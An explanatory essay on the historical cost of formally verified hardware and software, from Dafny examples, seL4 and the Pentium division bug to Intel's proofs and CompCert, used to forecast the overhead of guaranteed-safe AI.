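# The historical cost of verified systems as a forecast for provably safe AI

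## What verification overhead is and how it is counted

Formal verification means using a machine-checked proof to show that a computer system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must do or must never do. Since the 1980s researchers have produced such proofs for a small number of serious systems. These include parts of processors; the compilers CompCert and CakeML, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run; and seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the innermost layer of software, which controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Almost all other software runs without a proof, largely because proofs have been expensive. Verification overhead is the extra labour, money and delay that a verified system involves, along with any speed or features it gives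 up, relative to a comparable unverified system.

Several groups of researchers have proposed guaranteed-safe AI, in which a system acts only when there is a checkable proof that it meets a safety specification, or a bound on the probability that it does. Any estimate of the verification overhead this would add has to start from the systems people have already verified.

### A proof about one small function

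Dafny's guide *Getting Started with Dafny* introduces Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, using a function that returns the absolute value of a whole number x. The function returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. Most of what goes right and wrong in larger proofs already appears in this example.

A first attempt at a specification might require only that the result y is never negative. The function satisfies that. So does a function that ignores x and always returns 0, and a proof of that function's correctness would be perfectly valid and nearly worthless. A second condition shuts the impostor out:

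y ≥ 0, and (y = x or y = −x)

Only the absolute value fits this. A program that does exactly what a full specification like this one demands has functional correctness.

To check the function, Dafny turns each path through the code into a logical claim. On one path x < 0 and y = −x, so the claim is that −x ≥ 0 and that −x equals either x or −x. On the other path x ≥ 0 and y = x, and the claim is just as easy to prove. Dafny passes both claims to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true together. Here it looks for an x that takes the path and breaks the specification. Once it proves that no such x exists on either path, the specification holds for every integer.

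Dafny checks any code that calls the function against only the function's specification, not its body. This keeps large proofs manageable, since each piece needs checking only once. But a weak specification can also make proofs about the calling code fail. If the specification guarantees only that the result is never negative, Dafny cannot prove in the calling code that the absolute value of 3 is 3.

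The stronger specification still leaves a gap, because Dafny's integers have no upper or lower limit and a computer's usually do. A 32-bit integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart. Java's standard absolute-value function returns that value unchanged, so the result is negative. Error Prone, a tool that scans Java code for mistakes, has a warning for this case called *MathAbsoluteNegative*, and OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact* proposed a variant that raises an error instead. A proof over unlimited integers would miss the problem, while a proof over 32-bit integers would fail until the programmer excluded the bad input or changed the function. The choice of integers is therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything that is assumed correct when relying on a guarantee: the specification, the model of the hardware and environment,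 and the proof checker.

### Proof assistants and automated provers

Dafny is an automated prover, which means the programmer adds annotations and the tool searches for the proof. With a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, a person (or, recently, an AI) writes the proof and the tool checks it. A written proof for the absolute value example would be short, since it only has to split on whether x is negative and finish each case by arithmetic. The written proof for seL4 was about 200,000 lines long.

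Lean has a small core, confusingly also called a kernel, that only checks finished proofs. Lean's language reference explains that bugs in the tools that help people write proofs don't endanger the result, since the core rejects any bad proof they produce. The core also checks proofs the same way whoever wrote them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of 13 million lines that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote in Lean in 11 days. To trust that proof, someone needs to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it, but not the proof itself.

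Checking tools can fail too. Days after that announcement, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a few lines of nonsense that Lean displayed as a checked proof of the same theorem. The trick used an option that lets a proof rely on compiled code for a calculation. For one text operation, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. Lean's core was sound, and a standard command that lists a proof's assumptions revealed the extra one. Lean's guidance on validating proofs groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with possibly malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends rebuilding them in isolation and running independently written checkers on them, though no checker can determine whether a theorem means what its reader thinks it means.

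Proof assistants and automated provers both still require human labour. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 practitioners and analysed 29 of the interviews. Users of proof assistants complained of too much manual work. Users of automated provers spent their time guiding the proof search, and when it failed they often could not tell whether the program was wrong or the solver had stopped before reaching an answer. Eight of the 29 complained of unstable proofs, which can break after a slight edit to a definition.

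### Testing and certification

A test runs a program on one input and checks the answer. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held that testing can reveal bugs but never establish their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra also knew the exception, which is that a tester can try every input if the number of possible inputs is finite. The 32-bit absolute value function has about 4.3 billion inputs, which a laptop can work through in seconds. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128, which would take about 10^22 years at a billion tests a second. Testers therefore try only a sample of inputs. For the absolute value function, a million random inputs would have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of including Java's bad value.

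Tests also rest on assumptions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues point out in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that a test suite assumes its inputs resemble real ones, and that the test rig is rarely the machine the software will run on. The strictest level of the aircraft software standard DO-178C requires tests that exercise every decision in the code. Even those tests could miss wrong data in the tables that map a program's memory, because the program would still have taken an ordinary path through the code.

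Certification is an authority's judgement that a developer's evidence, which can include proofs, meets a standard. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, the higher levels require formal specifications and proofs about the design. Testing and inspection link that design to the code, as Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*. Code-level verification also proves that the code matches the design.

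### Where the extra cost falls

The overhead has five parts: writing the specification, writing the proof, upkeep, lost speed or features, and delay before release.

People tend to underestimate how much the specification adds to the overhead. The specification for the absolute value example was about as long as the code. In seL4, a much larger system, Klein and colleagues found that the specification of each operation grew in proportion to the code behind it. Eleven of the 29 practitioners in Brugger and colleagues' study said that verification is feasible only where the requirements are well defined, or of little use where they are unclear. *Towards making formal methods normal* (2020) includes the size of specifications, and the work of updating them, among the major costs of verifying realistic systems. It adds that engineering teams rarely write thorough specifications because they get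 little value in return.

Writing the proof has required scarce skills. Nineteen of the 29 said that verification takes a lot of expertise. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) makes what he calls a wild guess that a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like seL4's.

Proofs need upkeep after they are finished. Whenever a programmer changes verified code, someone has to repair every proof that relied on the old behaviour. Twelve of the 29 practitioners raised this problem, and Brugger and colleagues describe it as a major barrier for which no mature solutions exist. A product that changes every week needs much more of this repair work than a library that rarely changes.

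Verification can reduce speed and features because teams simplify programs to make them provable, or leave the fastest version unproved. Nine practitioners had to alter their code because their tool did not support some feature of the programming language. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, reports performance measurements in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), on the blog microkerneldude. Heiser's group wrote two file systems in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces a proof along with the code. The file systems moved data about as fast as hand-written versions but put roughly twice the load on the processor.

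Delay should be counted separately from labour, since a rival can release a product while the proof is still under way. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that small improvements to seL4 that took a day to write took two or three days to verify.

### The cost ratio

Specification, proof and upkeep are all work, so they share a unit with the work of building the system. That allows a simple cost ratio:

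R = (build + specification + proof + upkeep) / build

Upkeep here means only proof repair. The formula leaves out ordinary maintenance because both versions of a program need it. The other useful measure is person-years per thousand lines of code, which allows comparison between projects of different sizes. Many accounts instead use lines of proof per line of code, which is easy to count but a poor guide to effort.

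Suppose a team builds a 10,000-line controller for a medical pump in 4 person-years. The specification takes 1 person-year, the proof takes 10, and repairs take 1 a year for five years. Then R = (4 + 1 + 10 + 5) / 4 = 5. The verified controller takes 2 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 0.4 for the unverified one. At release, before any repairs, R is 3.75, so a quoted ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers.

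The same invented project gives a feel for what AI could do to the ratio:

| Case (person-years) | Build | Specification | Proof | Upkeep | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All work by hand | 4 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Proof ten times cheaper | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.75 |
| Proof and upkeep ten times cheaper | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Build, proof and upkeep ten times cheaper | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.25 |

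In the last row, AI writes ordinary code as well as proofs. If people keep writing specifications at the old pace, the ratio ends up higher than it started, even though the absolute gap shrinks from 16 person-years to 2.5. A hospital might look at the gap and find it trivial, while a company rushing to release a product might look at the ratio.

R also excludes lost speed, missing features and delay, as well as the savings from not having to track down bugs later. Heiser mentions these savings when comparing seL4 with Pistachio, an earlier, unverified kernel. The cost given for Pistachio excludes later bug-hunting, which Heiser says does not happen for seL4.

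### The choice of baseline

The ratio depends on which "comparable unverified system" is used as the denominator. Published multiples for seL4 alone range from 2 to 25. Klein et al. got the low figure by comparing the projected cost of verifying a second, similar kernel, with tools and experience already in hand, to a standard estimate for an ordinary one. Klein and colleagues later put the multiple at about five compared with good ordinary engineering. The figure of 25 came from a 2012 article whose baseline was a system with no verification, testing or quality assurance. Toby Murray (2015), of the seL4 team, called comparison with "rubbish" meaningless, and guessed that the figure came from dividing the project's total effort of about 25 person-years by a single person-year for a small kernel.

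The same kernel looks cheap next to other high-assurance software. Klein put the cost of verifying it at under $350 a line, compared with a quoted $1,000 a line for a Common Criteria evaluation at the second-highest level. Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, since such evaluations mostly address security and involve more than verification.

Both baselines are legitimate, but they suit different buyers. Someone choosing between a guaranteed-safe AI system and an ordinary chatbot will compare the cost of the safe system with that of ordinary engineering, and the overhead will look large. Where regulators already require costly assurance, the proof may replace some of that spending, and the verified system could be cheaper.

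### The forecasting question

Guaranteed-safe AI would be competitive if its cost, ability and speed of release were close enough to those of unverified frontier systems, the most capable general models of the day, for developers or users to choose it or for a government to require it at a bearable cost. The question is whether that can happen, in which uses, and by when.

Past verification costs are evidence about future ones because they show some regularity. In the seL4 records, Klein and colleagues found that effort rose in proportion to the length of a proof, and that the length of a proof rose with roughly the square of the size of the statement it proved. Together, these findings suggest that doubling a specification quadruples the proof work. If that held for AI provers and proof became ten times cheaper, the same budget would cover a specification only about three times as large.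 The evidence is thin, though. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, traces both findings to seL4, and a wider study found the squared relationship in only about 50 of some 200 collections of Isabelle proofs, with software proofs fitting best. Klein and colleagues say that a predictive model is still an open problem and that novel projects run a greater risk of underestimated costs, which would apply to an AI system with a safety guarantee because few verification projects would be as novel.

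The cost of proofs has also started to fall. Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that for most software, bugs had been expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them, but that AI was about to change this and writing the specification would become the hard part. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that had historically taken experts years. Past total costs are therefore a poor guide to what a proof will cost next year. They are more useful when broken down by component, because cheaper proof-writing does not by itself provide a specification, an accurate model of the hardware or a faster program.

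## Verified hardware, from the 1980s to today

Engineers first tried to prove a whole processor correct in the 1980s. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed VIPER, a deliberately simple 32-bit chip for uses such as aviation and nuclear plant control. The designers specified it at several levels of detail, from the effect of each instruction down to the logic gates, and intended to prove that each level matched the one above. Cohn's *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* gave a machine-checked proof for the top two levels. Cohn's *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (1988) took 114 pages to describe work on the next level down.

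By then VIPER was on sale, although its proof was unfinished. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor*, examined the claim that the proof extended to the gate level and found too little evidence for it. A reply in *The Formal Specification and Partial Verification of VIPER*, apparently from the designers, conceded that the proof was incomplete in its treatment of computer arithmetic. It added that no proof can cover a physical device, which may wear out or break. Charter Technologies, which had licensed the technology, sued the ministry over the claim but went into liquidation before the case reached court.

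Brock and Hunt worked at Computational Logic, a company in Austin, Texas, which had published a verified stack in 1989. The stack combined a processor design (FM8502), an assembler (Piton) and a compiler for a small language (Micro-Gypsy), so that a theorem about a source program also held for its execution at the gate level. The company also verified KIT, an operating system kernel of a few hundred instructions, though KIT ran on a different, idealised machine. Each layer was largely one researcher's project, and the compiler and KIT were both doctoral theses, which suggests that each layer took a few person-years. The researchers could keep every part small because none of it had to compete with a commercial product. CakeML's developers later ran a much more realistic language on a verified processor.

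### The Pentium division bug

Commercial chip makers had little reason to pay for proofs until 1994, when the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

The Pentium did long division in base 4. At each step the circuit held a remainder r, looked up a quotient digit q between −2 and 2 in a table, and computed the next remainder from the divisor d:

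r′ = 4r − q·d

The digits converge on the right answer as long as the remainder never exceeds two-thirds of the divisor in size. A few table entries that should have held 2 held 0. When a division used one of them, the remainder left the permitted range and later digits could not correct the error. Intel estimated that random inputs would trigger the error about once in nine billion divisions, so random testing had little chance of finding it. To cover every step of every division, a proof only has to show that the table's digit keeps the next remainder in range for every permitted remainder and divisor.

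Intel eventually offered a replacement Pentium to anyone who asked and took a $475 million charge. McLellan (2019), in *Formally Verifying Processor Security*, sums up management's reaction as "don't ever let this happen again" and dates Intel's first proofs about the Pentium's floating-point unit to 1996.

### Proofs about floating-point arithmetic

Floating-point arithmetic suits proof because its specification is short. The IEEE 754 standard requires the result of an addition, multiplication or division to equal the exact mathematical answer, rounded the way the program has selected. Warning flags and special values such as infinity add detail, but the standard defines most of their behavior too.

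Intel's rival AMD turned to theorem proving. J Moore and Matt Kaufmann of Computational Logic worked with AMD's Tom Lynch on the division program of the K5 processor, using ACL2, a prover that people steer by supplying intermediate results. The K5 began with an estimate x of 1/d and improved it twice by replacing x with x(2 − d·x). If x = (1 − e)/d, where e is the relative error, then

x(2 − d·x) = (1 − e)(1 + e)/d = (1 − e²)/d

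so an error of one part in a thousand becomes one part in a million. The hardware also rounds each intermediate result, and the proof had to show that these small errors could never add up to a wrong final answer. David Russinoff later applied ACL2 to the circuit description of AMD's Athlon and found bugs that extensive simulation had missed. At Centaur, a smaller chip maker, *Microcode Verification* describes how engineers used ACL2 to connect proofs about the hardware with proofs about microcode, the built-in programs that carry out a processor's more complicated instructions.

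Intel relied mainly on symbolic simulation, which runs the circuit description with variables in place of numbers. If the inputs to an AND gate are the variables a and b, its output is the expression "a and b", which covers all four cases at once. Simulating a whole adder this way gives a formula of the input bits for each output wire, and a tool compares these formulas with the specification's. One run can cover all 2^160 possible inputs to an operation on two 80-bit numbers.

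The formulas can also grow too large to store, especially for multiplication. To keep the formulas manageable, Intel's verifiers split multiplication and division into stages and proved the stages separately, as Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues explain in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*. The verifiers also let the simulator mark some signals as "unknown", because a result that is right when a signal is unknown is right whether the signal is 0 or 1.

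### Intel replaces tests with proofs

For about a decade Intel ran these proofs on top of a full testing programme, which Kaivola and colleagues say gave a poor return. Diligent testing finds most of the bugs and gets most of the credit, so a small proof effort finds nothing new and a thorough one finds only a few more bugs. Proof doesn't reduce the testing either, because testers target every interesting case they can list in the hope of also hitting the ones they didn't think of, and so they still have to exercise the parts already proved. The extra cost goes away only when proof replaces the tests.

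Intel did this for the execution cluster of the Core i7, the part of the processor that carries out more than 2,700 kinds of microinstruction (the small steps into which a processor breaks each instruction). The team kept early simulation and a moderate amount of stress testing, but dropped the tests that aim to cover every listed case. For each microinstruction it proved a statement of this form:

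assumptions ⇒ value written back = specification(source data)

The team also had to prove the assumptions about the cluster's internal state. This took an invariant with about 800 parts, a condition that holds when the chip starts and that every clock cycle preserves. The team turned the assumptions about the rest of the chip into automatic checks that ran during whole-chip simulations, and many of these assumptions needed correcting.

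The work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people at any one time. Kaivola and colleagues considered that comparable to a normal testing team for a cluster, "perhaps slightly on the high side". A typical Intel project of the time employed over 500 engineers for two to three years, so the proof effort was less than 2% of the labour. A cluster usually had a few hundred thousand lines of source code. At 300,000 lines, the effort would be about 0.07 person-years per thousand lines, though lines of hardware description are not equivalent to lines of software.

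Three bugs reached the first manufactured chips, the fewest of any cluster, and whole-chip testing found two more before manufacture. Two of the five were in areas where the proofs were not finished in time, and the other three came from wrong specifications. In one case, the circuit and its specification both reused material from an earlier project and lacked the same intended change, so the circuit matched its specification even though both were wrong.

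If a person-year cost $300,000, the 20 person-years came to $6 million, a little over 1% of the $475 million Pentium charge. But that figure leaves out most of the work that made the project possible. Intel had already verified floating-point circuits on the Pentium Pro, Pentium 4 and Core 2, and the Core i7 team reused code and proof strategies from those projects. Even so, the team finished some of the work only after the design had gone to manufacture. This was tolerable because Intel spent another 9 to 12 months preparing a chip for production.

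*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) describes full verification of execution engines as standard in virtually all Intel Core projects of the previous two decades. After the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which steal data through side effects of a processor's operation, Bar Kama and Kaivola used symbolic simulation to search the execution cluster for leaks and found previously unknown ones. The earlier proofs had not ruled out these leaks because they were about correct results, and a circuit can give correct results while leaking data.

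### Checking whole processors at Arm

*End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how Arm, which licenses processor designs to other companies, addressed the specification problem. The team translated Arm's reference manual by machine into a form that commercial model checkers could use. These tools automatically explore the states a design can reach, and the team used them to check each processor's behavior against the manual, including when several instructions were in progress at once. The team applied the method to eight processors, from simple microcontrollers to complex designs that execute instructions out of order, and in every one found bugs that would have been hard to catch by simulation.

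Because all eight processors had to conform to the same manual, Arm could spread the cost of the specification across them. But most of the checking was bounded, meaning it covered every behaviour only up to a set number of clock cycles. Bounded checking is very good at finding bugs, but it doesn't prove the whole processor correct. Unbounded proofs exist for smaller cores. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* reports one for an open-source processor, whose developers still recommend conventional testing alongside it.

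### What chip projects spend on checking

Intel and Arm are unusually capable, so surveys give a better picture of the industry. Harry Foster of Mentor, a chip-design software company now part of Siemens, has overseen a long series of them. In these surveys, "verification" means all checking of a design before manufacture, most of it simulation, and "first-silicon success" means that the first manufactured version was good enough for production.

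| Year | Project time spent on verification | Verification engineers per design engineer | First-silicon success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 46% | 0.6 | – |
| 2012 | 56% | 1.0 | – |
| 2014 | 56% | 1.1 | – |
| 2016 | 55% | 1.1 | about 30% |
| 2018 | 53% | about 1 | – |
| 2020 | – | about 1 | about 32% |
| 2022 | – | about 1 | – |
| 2024 | – | – | 14% |
| 2026 | about half | – | 5% |

The figures up to 2016 come from Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification*, and the 2018 figures come from Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report*. Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* (2020) covers 2020, and Siemens' *Part 8* covers 2022, when processor projects often had five verification engineers for each designer. The latest success rates come from Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) and *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).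 The 2026 time share, from Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), also covers projects on reprogrammable chips.

Designers also do a lot of checking, which took 47% of their time in 2016. With 10.5 designers and 11.6 verification engineers at a project's peak, only about 5.6 of 22.1 engineers' worth of work went into design, so the project took about four times the labour of the design alone. The same calculation for 2007 gives three times. These estimates are rough because they use peak staffing and treat everything verification engineers do as checking. In Siemens' *Part 5*, Foster complains that the industry's favourite statistic, that verification takes 70% of the effort, has no credible source. The estimates here are 67% for 2007 and 75% for 2016, so the 70% figure may not be far off.

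Formal tools spread slowly. By 2022, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, 35% of projects used formal property checking, in which engineers write properties for a tool to prove. 32% used tools that check ready-made properties, such as freedom from deadlock, and need no specialist. Both methods usually cover only selected properties, far less than the functional correctness Intel proved for its microinstructions.

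Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that the survey began recruiting participants differently in 2024, so the drop in first-silicon success from 32% to 14% may partly reflect who answered. The recruitment method did not change during the later fall from 14% to 5%, but Siemens has not established the cause. Processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to verify, were heavily represented in the 2026 sample. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points to interactions between hardware, software and power management, which can make a product fail even after every formal property has passed.

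### Why the overhead stayed high, and where proof paid

Between 2012 and 2018 the share of project time spent on verification barely changed, although designs became larger and more complex. Verification must therefore have become more productive, and chip makers used the gain to build bigger chips rather than to reduce verification's share of the work. They also had more to check, as security features, safety rules and multiple clocks became common. Simulation alone could not keep up. Kaivola and colleagues calculated that all the simulation Intel ran on a large server farm before manufacture amounted to no more than a few minutes of running time on one real processor.

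If cheaper proofs have the same effect in AI, developers may spend the savings on more capable systems, and the relative cost of assurance may hardly fall.

Formal proof was worthwhile where mistakes were expensive and the work could be reused. To fix a mistake, a chip maker may have to manufacture the chip again or replace chips it has already sold, as Intel did in 1994, whereas a software company can send out a fix overnight. New processors also have to run old programs, so much of the specification carries over from one generation to the next. Intel's verification engineers could start from two volumes of written instruction definitions, and struggled most with internal operations that nobody had documented properly.

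Intel's existing verification budget mattered just as much. Chip makers were already paying for verification teams as large as their design teams, so Intel could replace testers with proof engineers at little extra cost. A company that spends little on testing has no such budget to redirect.

### AI-written proofs for chips

AI tools are now common in chip verification, but few companies have built them into the whole process. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) found that 82.8% of participants used AI or machine learning, broadly defined, beyond the pilot stage, while 9.0% described it as broadly integrated. The main uses were debugging, writing tests and measuring coverage. In *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification* (2026), Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues at the chip maker Infineon used AI agents to find parts of a design that its formal properties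 did not cover and to write the missing properties, which measurably increased coverage.

AI has also started to do work that once required rare experts. Kaivola and colleagues called finding hardware invariants "something of a black art". *CIll* (2026) describes a way to give this job to ChatGPT-5.2. A model checker tries to prove that every clock cycle preserves a property. If the proof fails, the checker produces a state that breaks the property, often one the real processor could never reach. The language model uses this state to write a helper assertion that excludes such states. The checker tests that assertion too, so a bad guess wastes time but cannot make a false proof pass. The paper tests the method on processors that implement RISC-V, an open instruction set.

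Longer proofs followed within months. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) covers a design whose cores share memory and execute instructions out of order. AI agents wrote most of the proof scripts in Rocq. The agents could freely change invariants and intermediate results, since these don't affect the final theorem, but needed the researchers' approval to change the agreed design or specification. The researchers reviewed roughly 500 lines of definitions by hand.

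In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) had AI agents build a modern counterpart of the Computational Logic stack. Working alone with consumer AI subscriptions, Hickey went from application code through a verified compiler to a RISC-V processor design in five weeks. That is about a tenth of a person-year, while the older stack probably took several. The design was then sent for manufacture on a run shared with other small projects. No human wrote any of the circuit description or reviewed any of the proofs. Hickey argues that at this speed proof raises productivity, because it lets one person trust work that nobody has time to read. The comparison with Intel is weaker, since Hickey controlled every layer, while Intel's verifiers had to work with an existing, heavily optimised commercial design.

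Specifications remain the harder part to check. In *QiMeng-TheoremV* (2026), AI agents tried to prove the open-source PicoRV32 processor correct against a formal RISC-V specification, and the proof failed on an instruction called FENCE. RISC-V processors must ignore certain reserved fields in that instruction, but PicoRV32 treated one of them as a destination and wiped a register. The agents also made mistakes. Their first model of a floating-point operation had four errors in rare cases, and their description of a division circuit had wrong bounds on the remainder, the same quantity that went out of range in the Pentium. Tests and failed proofs exposed these errors because the agents had something independent to compare their models with. If one AI wrote both the circuit and its specification, the two could share a mistake, as Intel's did.

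Benchmarks also do not reliably measure how well AI writes specifications. *AssertLLM2* (2026) criticises earlier tests for giving the AI a finished, correct design to derive its assertions from. Engineers write assertions to find out whether a design is correct, so they cannot start from one already known to be correct. An assertion can also be true and provable yet catch no errors, like the first, weaker specification of the absolute value function.

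## CompCert: the cost of a verified compiler, 2005 to 2015

Even a correct processor will do the wrong thing if the compiler mistranslated the program. Makers of safety-critical software used to guard against this by turning off the compiler's optimizations, which make its output faster, and reviewing the assembly code by hand. In the mid-2000s Xavier Leroy, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, set out to prove a compiler correct instead. He wrote and verified that compiler, CompCert, in Rocq (then called Coq). Unlike the compiler in the Computational Logic stack, CompCert had to handle C, which industry already used, and produce code fast enough for aircraft.

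### Semantic preservation

CompCert's main theorem is about semantic preservation, which means that compiled code behaves only in ways the source program allows. As Leroy explained in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), a program's behaviour includes its inputs and outputs and whether it stops, runs forever or goes wrong, for example by reading past the end of an array. Suppose the compiler turns a source program S into a target program T without reporting an error. Then:

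S never goes wrong ⇒ every behaviour of T is a behaviour of S

The reverse need not hold, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. In *CompCert*, Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) give the example of a program that adds the results of two functions, f and g, each of which prints its own name. C allows either call to come first, so "fg" and "gf" are both correct. CompCert always calls g first, so the compiled program can only print "gf".

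If the source program goes wrong, the theorem guarantees nothing about the compiled code. The theorem also doesn't cover running time. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, so ordinary testing is needed to check whether CompCert accepts useful programs.

### How the proof works

In 2009 CompCert translated programs in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. Leroy gave each language a precise mathematical definition and proved separately that each pass preserves the program's behaviour. Running two such passes in sequence also preserves behaviour, so the separate proofs combine into a proof for all 14 passes.

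To prove a compiler pass correct, Leroy defined a relation between the states of the original program and those of the program the pass produces. The proof shows that if the two programs are in related states and the original takes a step, the new one can take steps with the same inputs and outputs that bring the two into related states again. Since they also start in related states, they stay matched for the whole run.

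Most of the insight goes into choosing the relation. Register allocation is the pass that assigns variables to the processor's registers, its small set of fast storage slots. Consider this fragment:

t1 = x + 1
t2 = t1 × 2
return t2

The program doesn't use t1 after the second line, so t1 and t2 can share a register. Leroy's relation requires a variable to match its register only if the program may still use the variable's current value. Requiring every variable to match would fail after the second line, when t2 has overwritten t1. The rest of the proof is then a routine check of each kind of instruction.

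### Proving a pass or checking its output

Register allocation also shows how to avoid some proof work. Two variables that the program needs at the same time must go in different registers, much as neighbouring countries on a map need different colours. Good colouring algorithms use heuristics that are hard to prove correct, but a finished colouring is easy to check. Leroy therefore left the colouring algorithm unproved and verified a small checker for its results. If the checker rejects a colouring, CompCert stops with an error.

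Proving that a checker for a compiler pass's output is correct gives as strong a guarantee as proving the pass itself. The checker has to run on every compilation, and in general a checker may reject some correct output, but programmers can improve the pass's heuristic without changing a proof. A guaranteed-safe AI system could benefit in the same way, but only where correct answers are much easier to check than to find, because a verified checker would make it unnecessary to prove anything about how the AI reached its answer.

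### Size and effort

Secondary accounts often quote 100,000 lines and six person-years for CompCert. Those figures date from the end of 2015, and earlier versions cost much less:

| Date | Nearest release | What the count covers | Lines of Rocq | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | none | back-end only | 35,000 | 1 |
| 2009 | 1.4 | back-end only | 37,000 | 2 |
| July 2009 | 1.4 | whole compiler | 42,000 | 3 |
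| 2011 | 1.8 | whole compiler | 50,000 | 4 |
| December 2015 | 2.6 | whole compiler | 100,000 | 6 |
| November 2026 | 3.17 | modules needed for 64-bit x86 | 149,000 | – |

The compiler's back-end optimizes the program and produces assembly code. The figures for the whole compiler come from Leroy's 2009 article, his 2011 talk *Verifying a compiler*, and work by Leroy and colleagues. The 2026 count comes from *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues) and may follow different counting rules.

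The back-end barely grew between the first two rows, but the effort doubled. The first theorem covered only programs that eventually stop, which was a problem because control software is supposed to run indefinitely. Leroy changed the definitions of the languages to cover programs that never stop, and had to adapt the proofs. Some of the extra person-year probably went into other improvements, but a better specification can clearly take much more work even when the program hardly changes.

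The later figures imply that productivity rose from 8,000 lines per person-year between 2009 and 2011 to 25,000 between 2011 and 2015. Better tools and more experience may explain part of the increase. The effort figures are also round numbers and may leave out work by outside contributors.

### The cost ratio

The July 2009 version is the easiest to compare with an unverified compiler. Of its 42,000 lines, 14% defined the compiler, 10% defined the languages and 76% were proof. The compiler therefore had about 5,900 lines in Rocq, plus roughly 1,000 written directly in the programming language OCaml. The three person-years include both writing the compiler and proving it correct, so the project took about 0.4 person-years per thousand lines of compiler. That is about six times the rough figure for Intel's execution cluster, although lines of Rocq and hardware description are hard to compare.

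Nobody built the same compiler without a proof, so the effort that would have taken has to be estimated. COCOMO, a standard formula for estimating software effort, gives 2.4 × 7^1.05 ≈ 18.5 person-months for a 7,000-line program by a small team. By that estimate, CompCert took about twice as much work as an unverified version would have. But Leroy had already spent years developing the OCaml compiler and might have written an unverified CompCert in six months, in which case the verified one took six times as much work.

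The first complete version of CompCert probably cost 2 to 6 times as much as an unverified compiler with the same modest set of optimizations. This estimate excludes later upkeep. Matching the speed of a leading compiler would have cost more.

### The speed of compiled code

CompCert is usually compared with GCC, a widely used free compiler with optimization levels from 0 (none) to 3. In Leroy's 2009 tests on a PowerPC processor, CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as GCC's at level 0, but 7% slower than GCC's at level 1 and 12% slower at level 2. In later tests by Leroy and colleagues, CompCert's code was about 10% slower than GCC's at level 1, 15% at level 2 and 20% at level 3. CompCert did worse on calculations with large matrices because it lacked aggressive loop optimizations.

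The gap has not closed. On small test programs, Wang and colleagues found that code from CompCert 3.17 took about 26% longer to run than code from GCC 15.2. The processors and test programs differ from the earlier ones, so this doesn't show that the gap has grown.

CompCert lags partly because each new optimization needs a proof. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes an example from Framatome, which uses CompCert for software that can shut down nuclear reactors. The software copies many small blocks of data, and CompCert compiled each copy separately and inefficiently. An unproved part of the compiler generated the copying instructions, so adding a complicated optimization there would have been risky. The researchers instead added a checked step that merges neighbouring copies and a proved step that generates the instructions.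 They had to change parts of CompCert's memory model, but they also reduced the amount of code that users have to trust.

AI may reduce the work needed for such improvements. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to port CompCert from Rocq to Lean, then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active work to speed up the compiled code while keeping the correctness theorem. On the small tests, code compiled by the best version ran 11.7% faster than code compiled by the original CompCert, which closed about half the gap with GCC. The same 24 hours on the Rocq version gave a 2.3% speedup. Part of the difference existed before the optimization began, and Wang and colleagues made only one attempt in each language.

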